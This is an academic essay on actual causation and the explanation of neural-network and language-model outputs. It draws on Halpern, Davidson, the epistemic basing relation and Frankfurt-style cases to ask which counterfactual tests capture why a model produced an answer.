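A theorem in Beckers's 2022 paper applies to causal models that contain only the inputs and the output, and in which no input affects another. In these models, holding some inputs at their actual values makes no difference, because they would have kept those values anyway. Halpern's test is then ordinary dependence on a minimal set of inputs. Many methods for explaining predictions assume this kind of model, so they cannot distinguish Alice's gender from her credit.

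Even a complete list of variables may not be enough to identify causes. Halpern concluded in 2008 that causation involves more than the equations linking the variables, and combined his theory with an account of what is normal by default. To apply such an account to a language model, researchers would have to decide what counts as normal for an attention head.

### Computing actual causes of predictions

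To test a single candidate cause under Halpern's definition, we may have to try every set of other variables that we could hold at their actual values. If we consider every candidate, each variable can be part of the cause, held fixed or left to respond, so a model with n variables has up to 3ⁿ combinations. For the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, that is about 5 × 10⁶⁸.

*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) presents an algorithm that finds every minimal cause of a prediction without trying each combination separately. The causes are input features, not components of the network. The algorithm requires a causal model of how the features affect one another, and each feature must be either 0 or 1.

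In their example, a network gives a loan applicant a default risk of 0.66, and the bank treats 0.5 or more as high. The applicant has a high income, high expenses and negative cashflow. High expenses are a cause, because changing them lowers the risk to 0.41. Negative cashflow is also a cause, but only if we hold unsecured debt at its actual value of 0, which is how the algorithm finds it. Otherwise, removing the applicant's negative cashflow would bring on unsecured debt, which would keep the risk high, much as B keeps Y on when A goes off.

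To save time, the algorithm leaves most features undecided and calculates the highest and lowest outputs the network could give however they are decided. If every output in that range gives the original prediction, the algorithm discards all those combinations at once. If none does, it has found a cause. Otherwise, it decides one more feature and repeats the calculation.

Strobel and colleagues tested it on artificial causal models with between 6 and 34 features. The network had four hidden layers and 480 hidden units in total. They did nine runs at each size and stopped any run that reached 180 seconds.

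| Features | Median time, new algorithm | Median time, exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.6 s | 3.6 s |
| 20 | 5.8 s | 92.0 s |
| 22 | 6.7 s | No run finished |
| 28 | 34.5 s | No run finished |
| 30 | 122.3 s (a third of runs did not finish) | No run finished |
| 34 | No run finished | No run finished |

The size of the network mattered much less. With 10 features, the median time was 3.9 seconds for a network with 96 hidden units and 4.4 seconds for one with 8,160. The number of variables in the causal model is therefore the main obstacle, and a causal model of a language model's own components would have far more than 34.

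One prediction often has many actual causes. Of the 115 runs that finished, 13% found exactly one minimal cause, 69% found more than one, and 30% found at least 15. The remaining 18% found none, because no change to the features moved the output far enough to count as a different outcome. Only 52 of the 10,885 causes consisted of a single feature, and about 40% contained more than eight. A list of 15 causes with eight features each may satisfy the definition but be of little use to the person who asked for an explanation.

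Strobel and colleagues also applied the algorithm to a network that flags American households receiving food assistance for an error review. They based the causal model's 20 features on the federal eligibility rules. The algorithm took a median of 4.6 seconds, against 43.2 for exhaustive search. When they ignored how the features affect one another, the median number of causes rose from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the causes were spurious according to the causal model. The network was an odd choice to explain because its accuracy was 62.8%, only slightly above the 60.3% from always guessing the more common answer, but this doesn't affect the comparison of algorithms.

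Urbaniak and colleagues replace the search with random sampling. Their method repeatedly picks a set of variables to hold fixed and a set of candidate causes that includes the factor of interest. It then runs the causal model twice with the same random noise, once with the candidates at their actual values and once with them at alternative values. For a yes-or-no outcome, a factor's score reflects how often the outcome stays the same in the first run and changes in the second. Factors can therefore be causes to different degrees, whereas Halpern's definition only classifies them as causes or not.

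A test of this used a version of the bank that makes some decisions at random. It checks the credit of 20% of women and 90% of men, and rejects anyone it does not check. When the method could hold the result of the credit check fixed, Alice's gender scored 0.263 and her credit 0.199. When it couldn't hold anything fixed, the order reversed, with 0.210 for gender and 0.240 for credit.

On a series of artificial problems, an exact search ran out of time at about 17 variables, while the sampling method reached between 73 and 145 within an hour. Urbaniak and colleagues report that the sampling method kept identifying causes correctly about 85% of the time, but they give two figures for how far this held, about 60 variables in one place and 89 in another. If an outcome depends on a factor only when we hold one particular set of variables fixed, the sampler may never try that set, and averaging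 over many other sets lowers the factor's score. The method also requires an existing causal model.

### What a model would have written

In most of the examples so far, every variable followed from the others by a fixed rule. But when a language model picks its tokens at random, a question like "What would the model have answered if the prompt had said 'Eiffel Tower'?" has no single answer until we decide whether to hold the random draw from the actual run fixed or draw again.

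Ravfogel and colleagues (2025), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, keep the randomness. They rely on a way of sampling called the Gumbel-max trick, which adds a separate random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total:

token = the one with the highest log(probability) + noise

Researchers can sample from a language model by adding independent Gumbel noise to each token's log-probability and choosing the token with the highest total. This picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it. To find out what the model would have written after a change to the prompt or to the model itself, they keep the noise fixed and recalculate the probabilities. If nobody recorded the noise, they can sample noise that would have produced the actual text.

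This method has an attractive property called counterfactual stability. Suppose the model wrote "Rome", and the change to the prompt raises the probability of "Rome" by a larger factor than that of "Paris". Then the counterfactual answer cannot be "Paris". It would be strange for a change that favours "Rome" over "Paris" to turn "Rome" into "Paris".

Beckers objected in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) that answers obtained by keeping the randomness fixed depend on how the sampler is built. A common sampler lists the tokens in a fixed order and gives each one an interval between 0 and 1 whose length equals its probability. It then draws one number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose interval contains that number.

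Suppose tokens a, b and c have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Under a changed prompt, the probabilities are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The sampler drew a on the actual run, and we want to know what it would have drawn under the changed prompt with the same random number.

If the order is a, b, c, the interval for a runs from 0 to 0.5, so the number must be below 0.5. Under the changed prompt, a covers 0 to 0.25 and b covers 0.25 to 0.75. The sampler would therefore have drawn a again if the number was below 0.25 and b otherwise, but could not have drawn c.

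If the order is a, c, b, the number is again below 0.5. But under the changed prompt, a covers 0 to 0.25 and c covers 0.25 to 0.5, so the alternative to a is always c. Ordinary use would never reveal which order the software follows, because both orders give every token the right probability on every prompt.

| Method | Chance of a | Chance of b | Chance of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number, order a, b, c | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
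| Same number, order a, c, b | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Same Gumbel noise | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| New draw | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Counterfactual stability doesn't determine what would have replaced a. The change halves the probability of a, doubles that of b and leaves that of c unchanged, so the condition allows either b or c to replace a. All three methods that keep the randomness satisfy the condition, yet they give different replacements.

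Beckers prefers the last row. He treats the draw as truly random, so the actual answer carries no information about what a different prompt would have produced. Anyone can find that out by running the model on the different prompt several times, even if the model is commercial and its sampler is secret. This approach also leaves out details that seem irrelevant. If a sampler uses the time of day to generate its random numbers, holding the randomness fixed makes the counterfactual answer depend on when someone asked the question.

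He also argues that stability can be the wrong goal. Suppose a model picks one of 1,000 outputs with equal probability, whatever the prompt. Stability then requires that the model would have given the same output to a different prompt. A method biased towards similar answers also makes counterfactual explanations harder to find, because someone looking for one wants small changes to the prompt that produce a very different answer.

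The objection shows that a model's probabilities alone don't determine what it would have output with the same randomness. However, if engineers have the sampler's code and a record of its random numbers, "with the same random number, this software would have written b" is a definite claim they can check. But this claim is about the model and the sampler together, and someone who wants to know how the prompt affected the model has little reason to care about the order of the tokens. For that purpose, it is better to say that the changed prompt halves the probability of a, which is true in every row of the table.

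### Whether this reconciles the two standards

Someone who holds the dependence standard can accept that Y would have been 0 if A had been 0 and B had stayed at 0. The claim specifies what changes and what stays the same, and an experiment confirms it. Someone who holds the history standard can treat the same experiment as evidence that A took part in producing Y. The two can therefore agree, with a test like Halpern's, that A belongs in an explanation of the output.

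They still have different reasons for choosing the test. An engineer who plans to delete A needs to know what B will do in response, so holding B at 0 would be a mistake. The definition also requires only that some suitable set of facts exists, so knowing that A is an actual cause of Y does not let anyone predict the result of an ablation unless they also know which facts to hold fixed. The rule that we may hold variables only at their actual values makes sense mainly if we want to know how this particular outcome came about. The definitions are therefore better understood as stating the history standard in counterfactual terms than as reconciling it with the dependence standard.

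Tests that hold part of what happened fixed capture the history standard imperfectly. They count something as a cause even if it only prevents a preventer, such as a head whose only effect is to switch off another head that would have changed the answer. That fits Lewis's broad idea of a causal history but not Hall's idea of production. Their results also depend on which variables are listed, even though the list makes no difference to what happened inside the network on a given run.

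Holding facts fixed can exaggerate a component's role. Suppose the earlier head adds 10 to the logit for "Rome" and makes a later neuron subtract 7, while the rest of the model puts "Rome" ahead of "Paris" by 5. "Rome" then leads by 8. Without the head, the neuron would have been inactive and "Rome" would still have led by 5. But if we switch the head off and hold the neuron's contribution at −7, "Paris" leads by 2, so the head is an actual cause under Halpern's definition. If we instead switch off the rest of the model's contribution, "Rome" still leads by 3. If each part can only be on or off, the rest of the model is not even part of a cause, although it would have produced "Rome" by itself.

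Despite these problems, the definitions can detect something that simpler tests of dependence miss. Beckers describes an employer who hires an applicant only if neither Billy nor Cindy rejects them. Billy rejects everyone who is religious, and Cindy rejects everyone who isn't. Changing an applicant's religion never changes the result, so an auditor who runs only that test concludes that religion makes no difference. To find the discrimination against a religious applicant, the auditor has to change the applicant's religion while holding Cindy's decision fixed. The auditor holds it fixed because Cindy did not reject this applicant.

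## Having a reason and acting on it

Suppose Billy rejects every religious applicant and every applicant with weak references. If he turns down a religious applicant with weak references, he has two reasons, and an auditor will want to know which one he acted on. A complete list of Billy's beliefs and desires would include both reasons without showing which one he acted on. Donald Davidson made this problem central to the philosophy of action in his 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001).

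### Davidson's challenge

Davidson holds that a reason for an action combines a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind with a belief that the action is of that kind. Someone who flips a switch may want to turn on the light and believe that flipping the switch will do it. If the light also warns a prowler that she is at home, her one action can be described as "flipping the switch" or "alerting the prowler", but her reason explains it only under the first description.

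Many philosophers at the time, influenced by Wittgenstein, thought that a reason explains an action by fitting it into a familiar pattern, not by causing it. A. I. Melden gave the example of a driver who raises his arm as he approaches a turn. The driver knows that he ought to signal and that raising his arm is the way to do it, so we understand the movement as signalling. Davidson replied that all this could be true even if the driver raised his arm for some other reason, such as to wave to a friend.

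In another of Davidson's examples, someone who poisons Charles wants to save him pain and also wants him out of the way. The poisoner may sincerely name the kinder motive and be wrong about which one led to the act, much as a model's account of itself may be wrong. Fritts, in *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*, sets out Davidson's argument in roughly these steps:

1. People can have a reason that would justify an action, and perform the action, without acting for that reason.
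2. So when we explain an action by the agent's reason, the word "because" must claim more than that the agent had the reason and that it favoured the action.
3. The best candidate for this further claim is that the reason caused the action.
4. So the reasons that explain an action are probably among its causes.

The third premise is the easiest to dispute, because Davidson defends it mainly by saying that nobody has offered a satisfactory alternative. His argument still persuaded most of the field. *Reasons, actions, and the will* credits him with demolishing the earlier consensus and making the causal view dominant again.

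One objection was that causes require laws, and there are no strict laws about what people with given reasons will do. Davidson answered that a causal claim implies only that some law covers the two events under some description. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, the law that covers them need not mention page numbers. For the same reason, "this attention head caused the answer" could be true of a network even if no strict law mentions attention heads.

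The argument supports the history standard most clearly when the agent has a second motive that would have been enough by itself. Suppose the poisoner acted on the wish to be rid of Charles, but also wished to save him pain. If the wish to save him pain was too weak to lead to murder by itself, both standards give the same answer, since Charles would have lived if the poisoner had not wanted him gone. But if that wish would have been enough, Charles would have died whichever motive we removed. There still seems to be a fact about which motive the poisoner acted on, and removing one motive at a time does not reveal it.

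A defender of the dependence standard could reply that a merciful poisoner would have picked a gentler poison, so the manner of the killing depends on the motive even if the killing does not. This reply works only when the two motives would have led to different details. A better reply uses a test like Halpern's, which removes the wish to be rid of Charles while keeping the other motive as inactive as it actually was. This is compatible with Davidson's argument, which requires the explanation to cite a cause of this particular action but leaves open whether causation is production or dependence with some facts held fixed.

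### Causes that work in the wrong way

Davidson recognised that acting for a reason takes more than being caused to act by it. In "Freedom to Act" (1973), he imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His reason caused him to let go, but he did not let go for that reason, or even intentionally.

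Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The obvious response is to require that the reason cause the action in the right way, but it is hard to define the right way without mentioning intention again. In 1963, Davidson hoped to state sufficient conditions for intentional action. He later concluded that freedom to act is a causal power that nobody can define without appealing to intention.

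Another response adds modal conditions, which concern what the agent would have done in other circumstances. If the climber had been letting go on purpose, he would have let the rope out slowly had he wanted to lower the man gently. David Horst argues in *Actions and Accidents* that such conditions do not repair the causal account. When people act intentionally, it is no accident that they do what they intend, and facts about other circumstances do not guarantee this in the actual case.

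Suppose, for example, that a second climber has excellent control of his hands and is about to let go on purpose, but the thought unnerves him and he drops the rope a moment too soon. If he had wanted to hold on or to lower the man gently, he would have done so. His movements match his wishes in every other situation we might ask about, yet this time he let go out of nerves. We could add a clause excluding nerves, but then we would need more clauses for tremors, cramps and every other mishap. A single clause excluding all mishaps would presuppose the distinction we wanted to explain.

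Networks could have deviant causal chains too. Suppose a model tends to answer "Rome" to any question about a place, and one head normally suppresses this tendency. In the prompt "The Colosseum is in", the word "Colosseum" happens to produce such a large activation that the head stops suppressing it, and the model answers "Rome". The explanation "It answered 'Rome' because the prompt mentions the Colosseum" names a real cause, and replacing "Colosseum" with "building" would change the answer. But most people would take the explanation to mean that the model had retrieved the Colosseum's location. Under the history standard, an explanation is unfaithful if it implies a retrieval that didn't happen.

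Further changes to the prompt might reveal the problem. If other unusual words also disable the head, the model will place landmarks from Paris and Cairo in Rome. But if only "Colosseum" disables it, the model will retrieve every other landmark's location normally, and its answers to all these prompts will match those of a model that had retrieved the Colosseum's location too. As with the second climber, we could find out what happened only by examining the run itself.

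### Replies that do not rely on causes

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) gives a different account of how reasons explain actions. Her best-known example is someone pumping poisoned water into a house where Nazis live. In Fritts's version, we ask the woman at the pump why she is moving her hand up and down, and she says that she is pumping water. If we ask why she is pumping, she says that she is poisoning the Nazis. Each time, she names a larger action that includes the one we asked about, and she never mentions a mental state that came before it.

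Fritts defends a view of this kind, on which the reason for an action is another action. Someone cracks eggs because she is making omelettes, and cracking eggs is part of making omelettes. On this view, wanting something is not yet a reason. A person who is trying to gain weight may want to skip dinner without treating that desire as a reason to do so. Fritts accepts that the view must meet Davidson's challenge, and says that earlier versions left unclear how they could do so. She argues that the larger activity explains the smaller action because both belong to one structure of practical reasoning, with the smaller action as its conclusion.

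The challenge is still difficult for this view. Suppose the woman also gets a wage for pumping, so that the same strokes of the pump poison the Nazis and earn her money. If she is pumping only for the money and merely knows about the poison, "she is poisoning the Nazis" is true but doesn't give her reason. A defender can say that her pumping is the conclusion of her reasoning about wages and not of her reasoning about poison. But that is close to what Davidson wanted explained, since she could have gone through either piece of reasoning and acted on the other.

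Lilian O'Brien, in *Action Explanation and Its Presuppositions*, concedes more to Davidson, accepting that people who ask for someone's reason take it for granted that the relevant mental states caused the action. But she argues that the explanation only presupposes this causation, and that the rational connection explains the action by letting us see what the person found worthwhile in it. In the same way, "Anna has stopped smoking" presupposes that Anna used to smoke, although that is not what the speaker is trying to tell us.

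If O'Brien is right, Davidson was wrong to think that reason explanations are a kind of causal explanation. This matters less for faithfulness. An explanation that cites the kinder motive for poisoning Charles would still be inaccurate if that motive played no part, because it would presuppose something false. The history standard applies to what an explanation implies as well as what it states, so it is compatible with O'Brien's account of where the explanatory force comes from.

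### Believing something for a reason

People can also have a good reason for a belief but hold it for a bad one. Philosophers use the term "basing relation" for the link between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes causal accounts of this link and the most famous objection to them, which Keith Lehrer raised in 1971.

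Lehrer imagined a superstitious lawyer whose client is accused of eight murders. The evidence suggests that the client committed the first seven, and everyone assumes he committed the eighth. The lawyer believes his client is innocent of the eighth because of a tarot reading. He then reexamines the evidence and finds a complicated but correct argument for the same conclusion. The murders are so horrible that he badly wants to think the killer of all eight has been caught. Only his faith in the cards overcomes this wish, and the argument alone would not have convinced him. Lehrer nevertheless thought that the argument could give the lawyer knowledge that his client is innocent of the eighth murder, which suggests that a belief can rest on a reason that did not cause it.

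Marshall Swain tried to keep the causal approach and agree with Lehrer by using a counterfactual. Very roughly, a reason that did not cause a belief is a pseudo-overdeterminant of it if the reason would have caused the belief in the absence of the actual causes, supposing that the person still had both the reason and the belief. Swain applied this to the lawyer as follows:

- The cards are the actual cause, so we imagine that the lawyer never consulted them.
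- We also suppose that he still knows the argument and still believes his client is innocent.
- His wish to think the client guilty would have prevented that belief, so in the imagined case he can't have the wish.
- Without the wish, the argument would have convinced him.

The lawyer's belief therefore rests on the argument as well as the cards. But this counterfactual is strange because it holds the belief fixed and changes whatever else it must to keep it. If we take away the cards and let everything else respond, the lawyer goes back to thinking his client guilty. If we take away the argument, he goes on believing the cards. An ordinary test of dependence therefore gives the same result as the causal account, which is that his belief rests on the cards alone. Alvin Goldman had the same intuition and denied that someone who believes something solely because of the cards knows it.

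Joseph Tolliver found a case in which Swain's condition gives the wrong result. A student measures the length of a pendulum and calculates its period, the time it takes to complete a swing. Her belief about the period therefore rests on her belief about the length. But she also knows how to calculate the length from the period. According to Tolliver, if she had held both beliefs without measuring the pendulum, her belief about the period would have led her to the length. Swain's condition therefore wrongly implies that her actual belief about the length rests partly on her belief about the period.

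*Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy 2017) describes another alternative to the causal account, in which a belief rests on a reason if, roughly, the person would revise or abandon the belief after losing the reason. This works well for the lawyer, who would keep his belief without the argument. But like ablating one component at a time, it has trouble with redundancy. Someone with two sufficient reasons might keep the belief after losing either one, so the belief would seem to rest on neither.

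Kevin McCain's account is closer to the tests that hold part of what happened fixed. He requires each reason to be an actual, direct cause of the belief. The reasons together must also be enough to sustain the belief without its other direct causes. The directness requirement excludes Alvin Plantinga's example of a deviant causal chain, in which someone is so startled to see Sylvia that he spills hot tea on his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped cause this belief, but only indirectly, through the spill and the pain.

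The directness requirement also excludes some ordinary reasoning. If Sally draws one conclusion from her evidence and a second conclusion from the first, then according to McCain the second depends on the evidence but does not rest on it. In the backup network, his requirement would mean that Y rests on D but not on A, since A affects Y only through D. This is too narrow for explaining an output, because an account of how a model answered "Rome" would have to leave out everything before the last step.

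### Information that a network encodes but does not use

A network can have access to information without using it, just as the lawyer knew an argument that did not convince him. For example, the input might include an applicant's postcode, which often indicates their race. The network might also encode race, so that some pattern of activations differs between applicants of different races. Neither fact shows whether race affected a decision.

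Researchers often look for encoded information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. If a probe can predict applicants' race from the activations at layer 10, that information is available at layer 10. But the rest of the network may ignore the pattern the probe relies on. Head H in the earlier example always copies the input, so a probe trained on H's output would predict the input perfectly whether or not the network used H to compute its score.

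A probe can even detect something the network has not computed. Suppose one neuron is active when the applicant is married and another when the applicant has children. A flexible enough probe could learn to detect whether exactly one of these is true, although no component of the network combines the two signals. Researchers can reduce this risk by using simple probes, but a simple probe still shows only what can be read from the activations.

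Researchers have to intervene to find out whether the network uses the information. They could remove the pattern that encodes race and see whether the decision changes, though this test faces the difficulties with backups and abnormal states described earlier. They could also strengthen the pattern, but a change in the decision would then show only that the network can respond to it, as the backup network can respond to B.

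Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, explain neurons in terms of the propositions that their activations support. They run a network on a sample of inputs and list a neuron's activation on each one. They treat this list as a reason, which raises the probability of the cases where the neuron is active and lowers the probability of the others. The strength with which the neuron supports a proposition depends on how much the odds of the proposition change:

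strength = ½ × log(odds after ÷ odds before)

For example, suppose two of four equally likely images show the digit 3, and a neuron has an activation of 2 on those two and 0 on the others. The method multiplies each image's probability by e raised to the activation, which is about 7.4 for the first pair and 1 for the second, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The odds that an image shows a 3 rise from 1 to about 7.4, so the strength is 1. One neuron can support several propositions, and researchers can interpret a group of neurons by adding up their lists.

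Hornischer and Leitgeb applied this to LeNet, a network for recognising handwritten digits, using 1,024 test images. Neurons supported or opposed "the image shows a 3" weakly in the early layers and more strongly in the later ones. But these strengths are calculated entirely from activations on ordinary runs, so by themselves they measure what a neuron encodes, and head H would have the same strengths whether or not the network used it.

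They therefore tested the interpretation separately by intervening on 20 neurons at a time in a hidden layer. In this table, m is a neuron's average activation and a is its activation on the current image.

| Images | Neurons changed | New activation | Result that counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those showing the chosen digit | The 20 that most strongly oppose it | m − 3a | Any other digit | 100% for every digit except 1 |
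| Those showing other digits | The 20 that most strongly support it | m − 5a | The chosen digit | About 60% for every digit except 3, 4 and 9 |

The second test is much harder, as Hornischer and Leitgeb point out, because only one of the ten digits counts as a success. A rate of about 60% is therefore good evidence that later layers respond to these neurons roughly as their strengths predict, but it is weaker evidence about why LeNet classified a particular image as it did. In the first test, a neuron with an average of 1 and a current activation of 2 is changed to −5, which may be far outside its normal range. Also, the neurons that can change a correct answer to a wrong one need not be the ones that produced the correct answer.

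### Whether networks have reasons at all

Hornischer and Leitgeb use "reason" to mean something that supports a proposition, as black clouds are a reason to expect rain. Davidson asked about the reasons people act on. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that methods for explaining AI systems do not identify reasons of this second kind. He considers two families of views about what reason explanations are.

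On causal and dispositional views, such as Davidson's, a reason is a state that helps cause a decision or disposes someone to make it. Graff objects that it is unclear how such states in an opaque model could amount to the normative attitudes that motivating reasons involve, such as taking something to count in favour of a decision. For example, a high activation for "low income" may lower an applicant's score without the model regarding low income as a reason not to lend.

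Interpretative views hold that a reason explanation shows why the decision seemed good to the decision-maker. Whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer further questions about why it seemed good, and the decision-maker must have recognisable concerns and beliefs. A loan officer can explain why low income matters to her, but a list of influential features doesn't include such an explanation. Graff denies that opaque models or the methods for explaining them meet these conditions. He recommends treating the explanations these methods produce as causal, and warns that talk of reasons could lead people to rely on the models too much.

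Zerilli defends the opposite view in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022). He argues that an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires, or something close to them, is often enough for judging whether an automated decision is justified. The explanation must track the system's behaviour but need not match the underlying computation. He relies on Daniel Dennett's idea that we can predict a chess computer's moves by treating it as a rational player that wants to win and knows the rules. Officials and judges also explain their decisions by citing beliefs and aims, and we don't expect them to describe the brain activity involved.

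Graff's objection is strongest against the claim that a model literally regards something as a good reason. Zerilli doesn't need that claim, since he can treat the model as if it had beliefs and desires, but his proposal then faces Davidson's challenge in another form. Suppose a chess computer makes a knight move that both attacks the opponent's queen and protects its own king. Either aim makes sense of the move, and if the two aims recommend the same moves in most positions, the computer's behaviour may not show which one determined its choice. That doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the move was good. But a low-income applicant who suspects that a bank rejected her because of her race needs to know what the bank's model based its decision on, because her income might justify the decision even if it played no part in producing it.

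## Whether an unexercised capacity can explain an action

Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant with a low income, and the bank tells her that the model would have approved her if her income were higher. The bank is describing a modal capacity, a property that consists in what a thing would or could do in other circumstances. The model didn't exercise this capacity on her application, so the capacity may have nothing to do with why the model rejected her. Philosophers have debated whether unexercised capacities can explain what people do, usually to decide when someone is morally responsible for an action.

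### Frankfurt's case

Most philosophers once accepted that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) argued that this principle is false. He imagined a man, Jones, who decides to do something for his own reasons and then receives a terrible threat demanding that he do it. If Jones is so terrified that he forgets his earlier decision and acts because of the threat, he isn't responsible for what he does. If he instead acts only on his original decision, Frankfurt thinks the threat doesn't reduce his responsibility, even though it would have moved him if he hadn't already made up his mind. Frankfurt concedes that it would be hard to tell which of these had happened, or whether Jones had acted on two motives that were each sufficient.

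A critic could object that Jones was still able to defy the threat and accept the penalty. Frankfurt therefore replaced the threat with a man called Black, who wants Jones to do something and watches him make up his mind. If Black sees that Jones is about to decide against it, he will force Jones to decide in favor, perhaps by hypnosis or by manipulating his brain. But Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet everything happens just as it would have if Black had never been there. *Responsibility and Control* (Fischer 1982) describes a version in which Black has a computer linked to a device in Jones's brain, which would make Jones vote for Reagan if he showed any inclination to vote for Carter. Jones chooses Reagan on his own, so the computer only monitors him.

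Peter van Inwagen replied that Jones did have an alternative. If an event's causes are essential to it, a vote that the computer brought about would have been a different event from the one Jones brought about, so Jones could have avoided that particular vote. Fischer answered that this doesn't give Jones control, because the computer would have overridden his reasoning. Van Inwagen's way of counting events would also remove the conflict between the two standards in the backup network. An output of 1 that came through B would be a different event from an output of 1 that came through A, so ablating A would prevent the original output. But ablating any cause of any output would then prevent that output, and we would have to know what caused an output before we could say whether an ablation had changed it.

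Many philosophers explain the verdict about Jones with the actual-sequence view, which holds that an action's freedom depends only on how it actually came about. Fischer (2012), in *Responsibility and the Actual Sequence*, distinguishes what brings an action about from what makes it inevitable. Jones's own reasons brought about his vote, while Black's readiness to intervene helped make the vote inevitable but played no part in bringing it about.

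In a passage that Fischer discusses, Randolph Clarke points out that if earlier events determine everything we do, the processes that bring about our actions also rule out the alternatives. Fischer accepts that Frankfurt's case differs in this respect and treats it as only a first step, which suggests that a lack of alternatives doesn't remove responsibility by itself. A forward pass resembles the situation Clarke describes, since the input and the weights together fix the output probabilities. So a network has the capacity to respond differently only in the sense that it would do so in different circumstances.

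### Responding to reasons

The actual-sequence view leaves open which causal histories make an action free. A popular answer is reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to act differently if there were sufficient reason to. In *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* (2022), the philosopher Jingbo Hu gives the example of Emma, who is playing a video game. She is reasons-responsive if, for instance, she would stop to drive her best friend to hospital. Someone playing compulsively might carry on.

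Black seems to deprive Jones of this capacity, because Jones would have ended up doing the same thing whatever reasons he had. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza responded in 1998 by applying the test to the mechanism that produced the action instead of to the whole person:

1. Identify the mechanism that actually operated, such as Jones's ordinary deliberation.
2. Hold that mechanism fixed and imagine situations in which there is sufficient reason to act differently.
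3. Ask whether the person would recognise those reasons and act on them.

Black's device did not operate, so we leave it out of the imagined situations. In those situations, Jones's own deliberation would have led him to act differently, so it passes the test. Fischer and Ravizza require a mechanism that lets people recognise a range of reasons in an understandable pattern. But the mechanism only has to make them act on a sufficient reason in at least one imagined situation, so people who see that they ought to stop and carry on anyway can still meet the requirement.

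### The challenge of irrelevance

Carolina Sartorio argued that this test conflicts with the view that inspired it. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The freedom of an action depends only on how the action actually came about.
2. Reasons-responsiveness consists in what would happen in other circumstances.
3. What would happen in other circumstances is not part of how the action came about.
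4. So reasons-responsiveness is irrelevant to the freedom of the action.

In Sartorio's example, Frank shoots his enemy Furt out of revenge, but would have refrained if he had learned that Furt had five dependent children. Insensitive Frank shoots a similar enemy for similar reasons, and would have done so even if he had known about the children. On a reasons-responsiveness theory, only Frank acts freely. Yet the same kinds of motive and mental state seem to have led to both shootings.

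We can reproduce the puzzle with two tiny networks. Each has an input for revenge and an input for knowing about the children, and each outputs "shoot" if its score is above 0. Frank's score is the revenge input minus the children input, while Insensitive Frank's score is the revenge input alone.

| Run | Revenge | Children | Frank's score | Insensitive Frank's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual run | 1 | 0 | 1 (shoots) | 1 (shoots) |
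| Children known about | 1 | 1 | 0 (does not shoot) | 1 (shoots) |

On the actual run, every activation is the same in both networks. Frank's network has a connection from the input for children, but that input is 0, so the connection adds nothing to the score. An attribution graph would therefore show revenge as the only contributor in both networks.

Hu thinks the argument relies too heavily on an unclear notion of what belongs to an actual sequence. Fischer, for example, allows actual sequences to have modal features, so he can reject the third premise. To avoid a dispute about words, Hu restates the challenge as three claims that cannot all be true:

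- Reasons-responsiveness is essential to moral responsibility.
- When a person does not exercise it, reasons-responsiveness is irrelevant to the causal explanation of what they did.
- Whatever is irrelevant to the causal explanation of an action is irrelevant to responsibility for it.

The second claim has some appeal. If a fragile glass falls and doesn't break, its fragility seems to have nothing to do with why it is still intact. The third comes from Frankfurt's reason for ignoring Black. Hu adds that people who reject Frankfurt's verdict may also face the challenge, because judgements of responsibility often seem to be judgements about how far someone's motives explain what they did. Excuses such as "I was forced" work by offering another explanation.

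The second claim is the important one for neural networks. If it is true, a complete explanation of why Frank's network shot on the actual run would not need to mention that the network could respond to the children.

### Absences as causes

Sartorio answers by including absences in the causal history. Frank shoots Furt partly because he wants revenge and partly because there is no sufficient reason not to, such as Furt having children who depend on him. The absence of children does not cause Insensitive Frank to shoot, since their existence would not have stopped him. On this view, their causal histories differ, and sensitivity to reasons is a matter of actual causes. Hu (2020), in *Reasons-Responsiveness, Action and Control*, illustrates the view with two drug users. The non-addict takes the drug partly because nobody is offering him £500 to stop, but that absence plays no part in the addict's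 behaviour.

This proposal fits the two networks if we accept an interventionist account of causes. In Frank's network, changing the input for children from 0 to 1 prevents the shooting, so its actual value of 0 is a cause. The same value isn't a cause in Insensitive Frank's network. But the proposal doesn't fit Hall's account of production, because he holds that absences can't produce anything.

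Counting absences as causes could also make causal histories enormous. Hu points out that the causes of someone's journey to work would include the absence of an alien attack, and that Sartorio seems to rely on intuition to decide which absences matter. Similarly, the causes of a language model's answer would include the absence of every phrase that would have changed it. We could limit the list to changes that someone has a reason to ask about, but then the list would depend partly on our interests, not only on what happened during the run.

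Clarke raises different objections. If reasons are a person's own desires and beliefs, someone could respond to them perfectly while being insane and completely out of touch with the world. If reasons are facts, a negligent person might miss a good reason to stop, and might have missed many others had they been present. Neither the reason she missed nor the absence of the others causes her action, but she was able to notice them, and this ability seems to be an important part of her freedom. A list of causes would therefore omit some of the sensitivity that matters.

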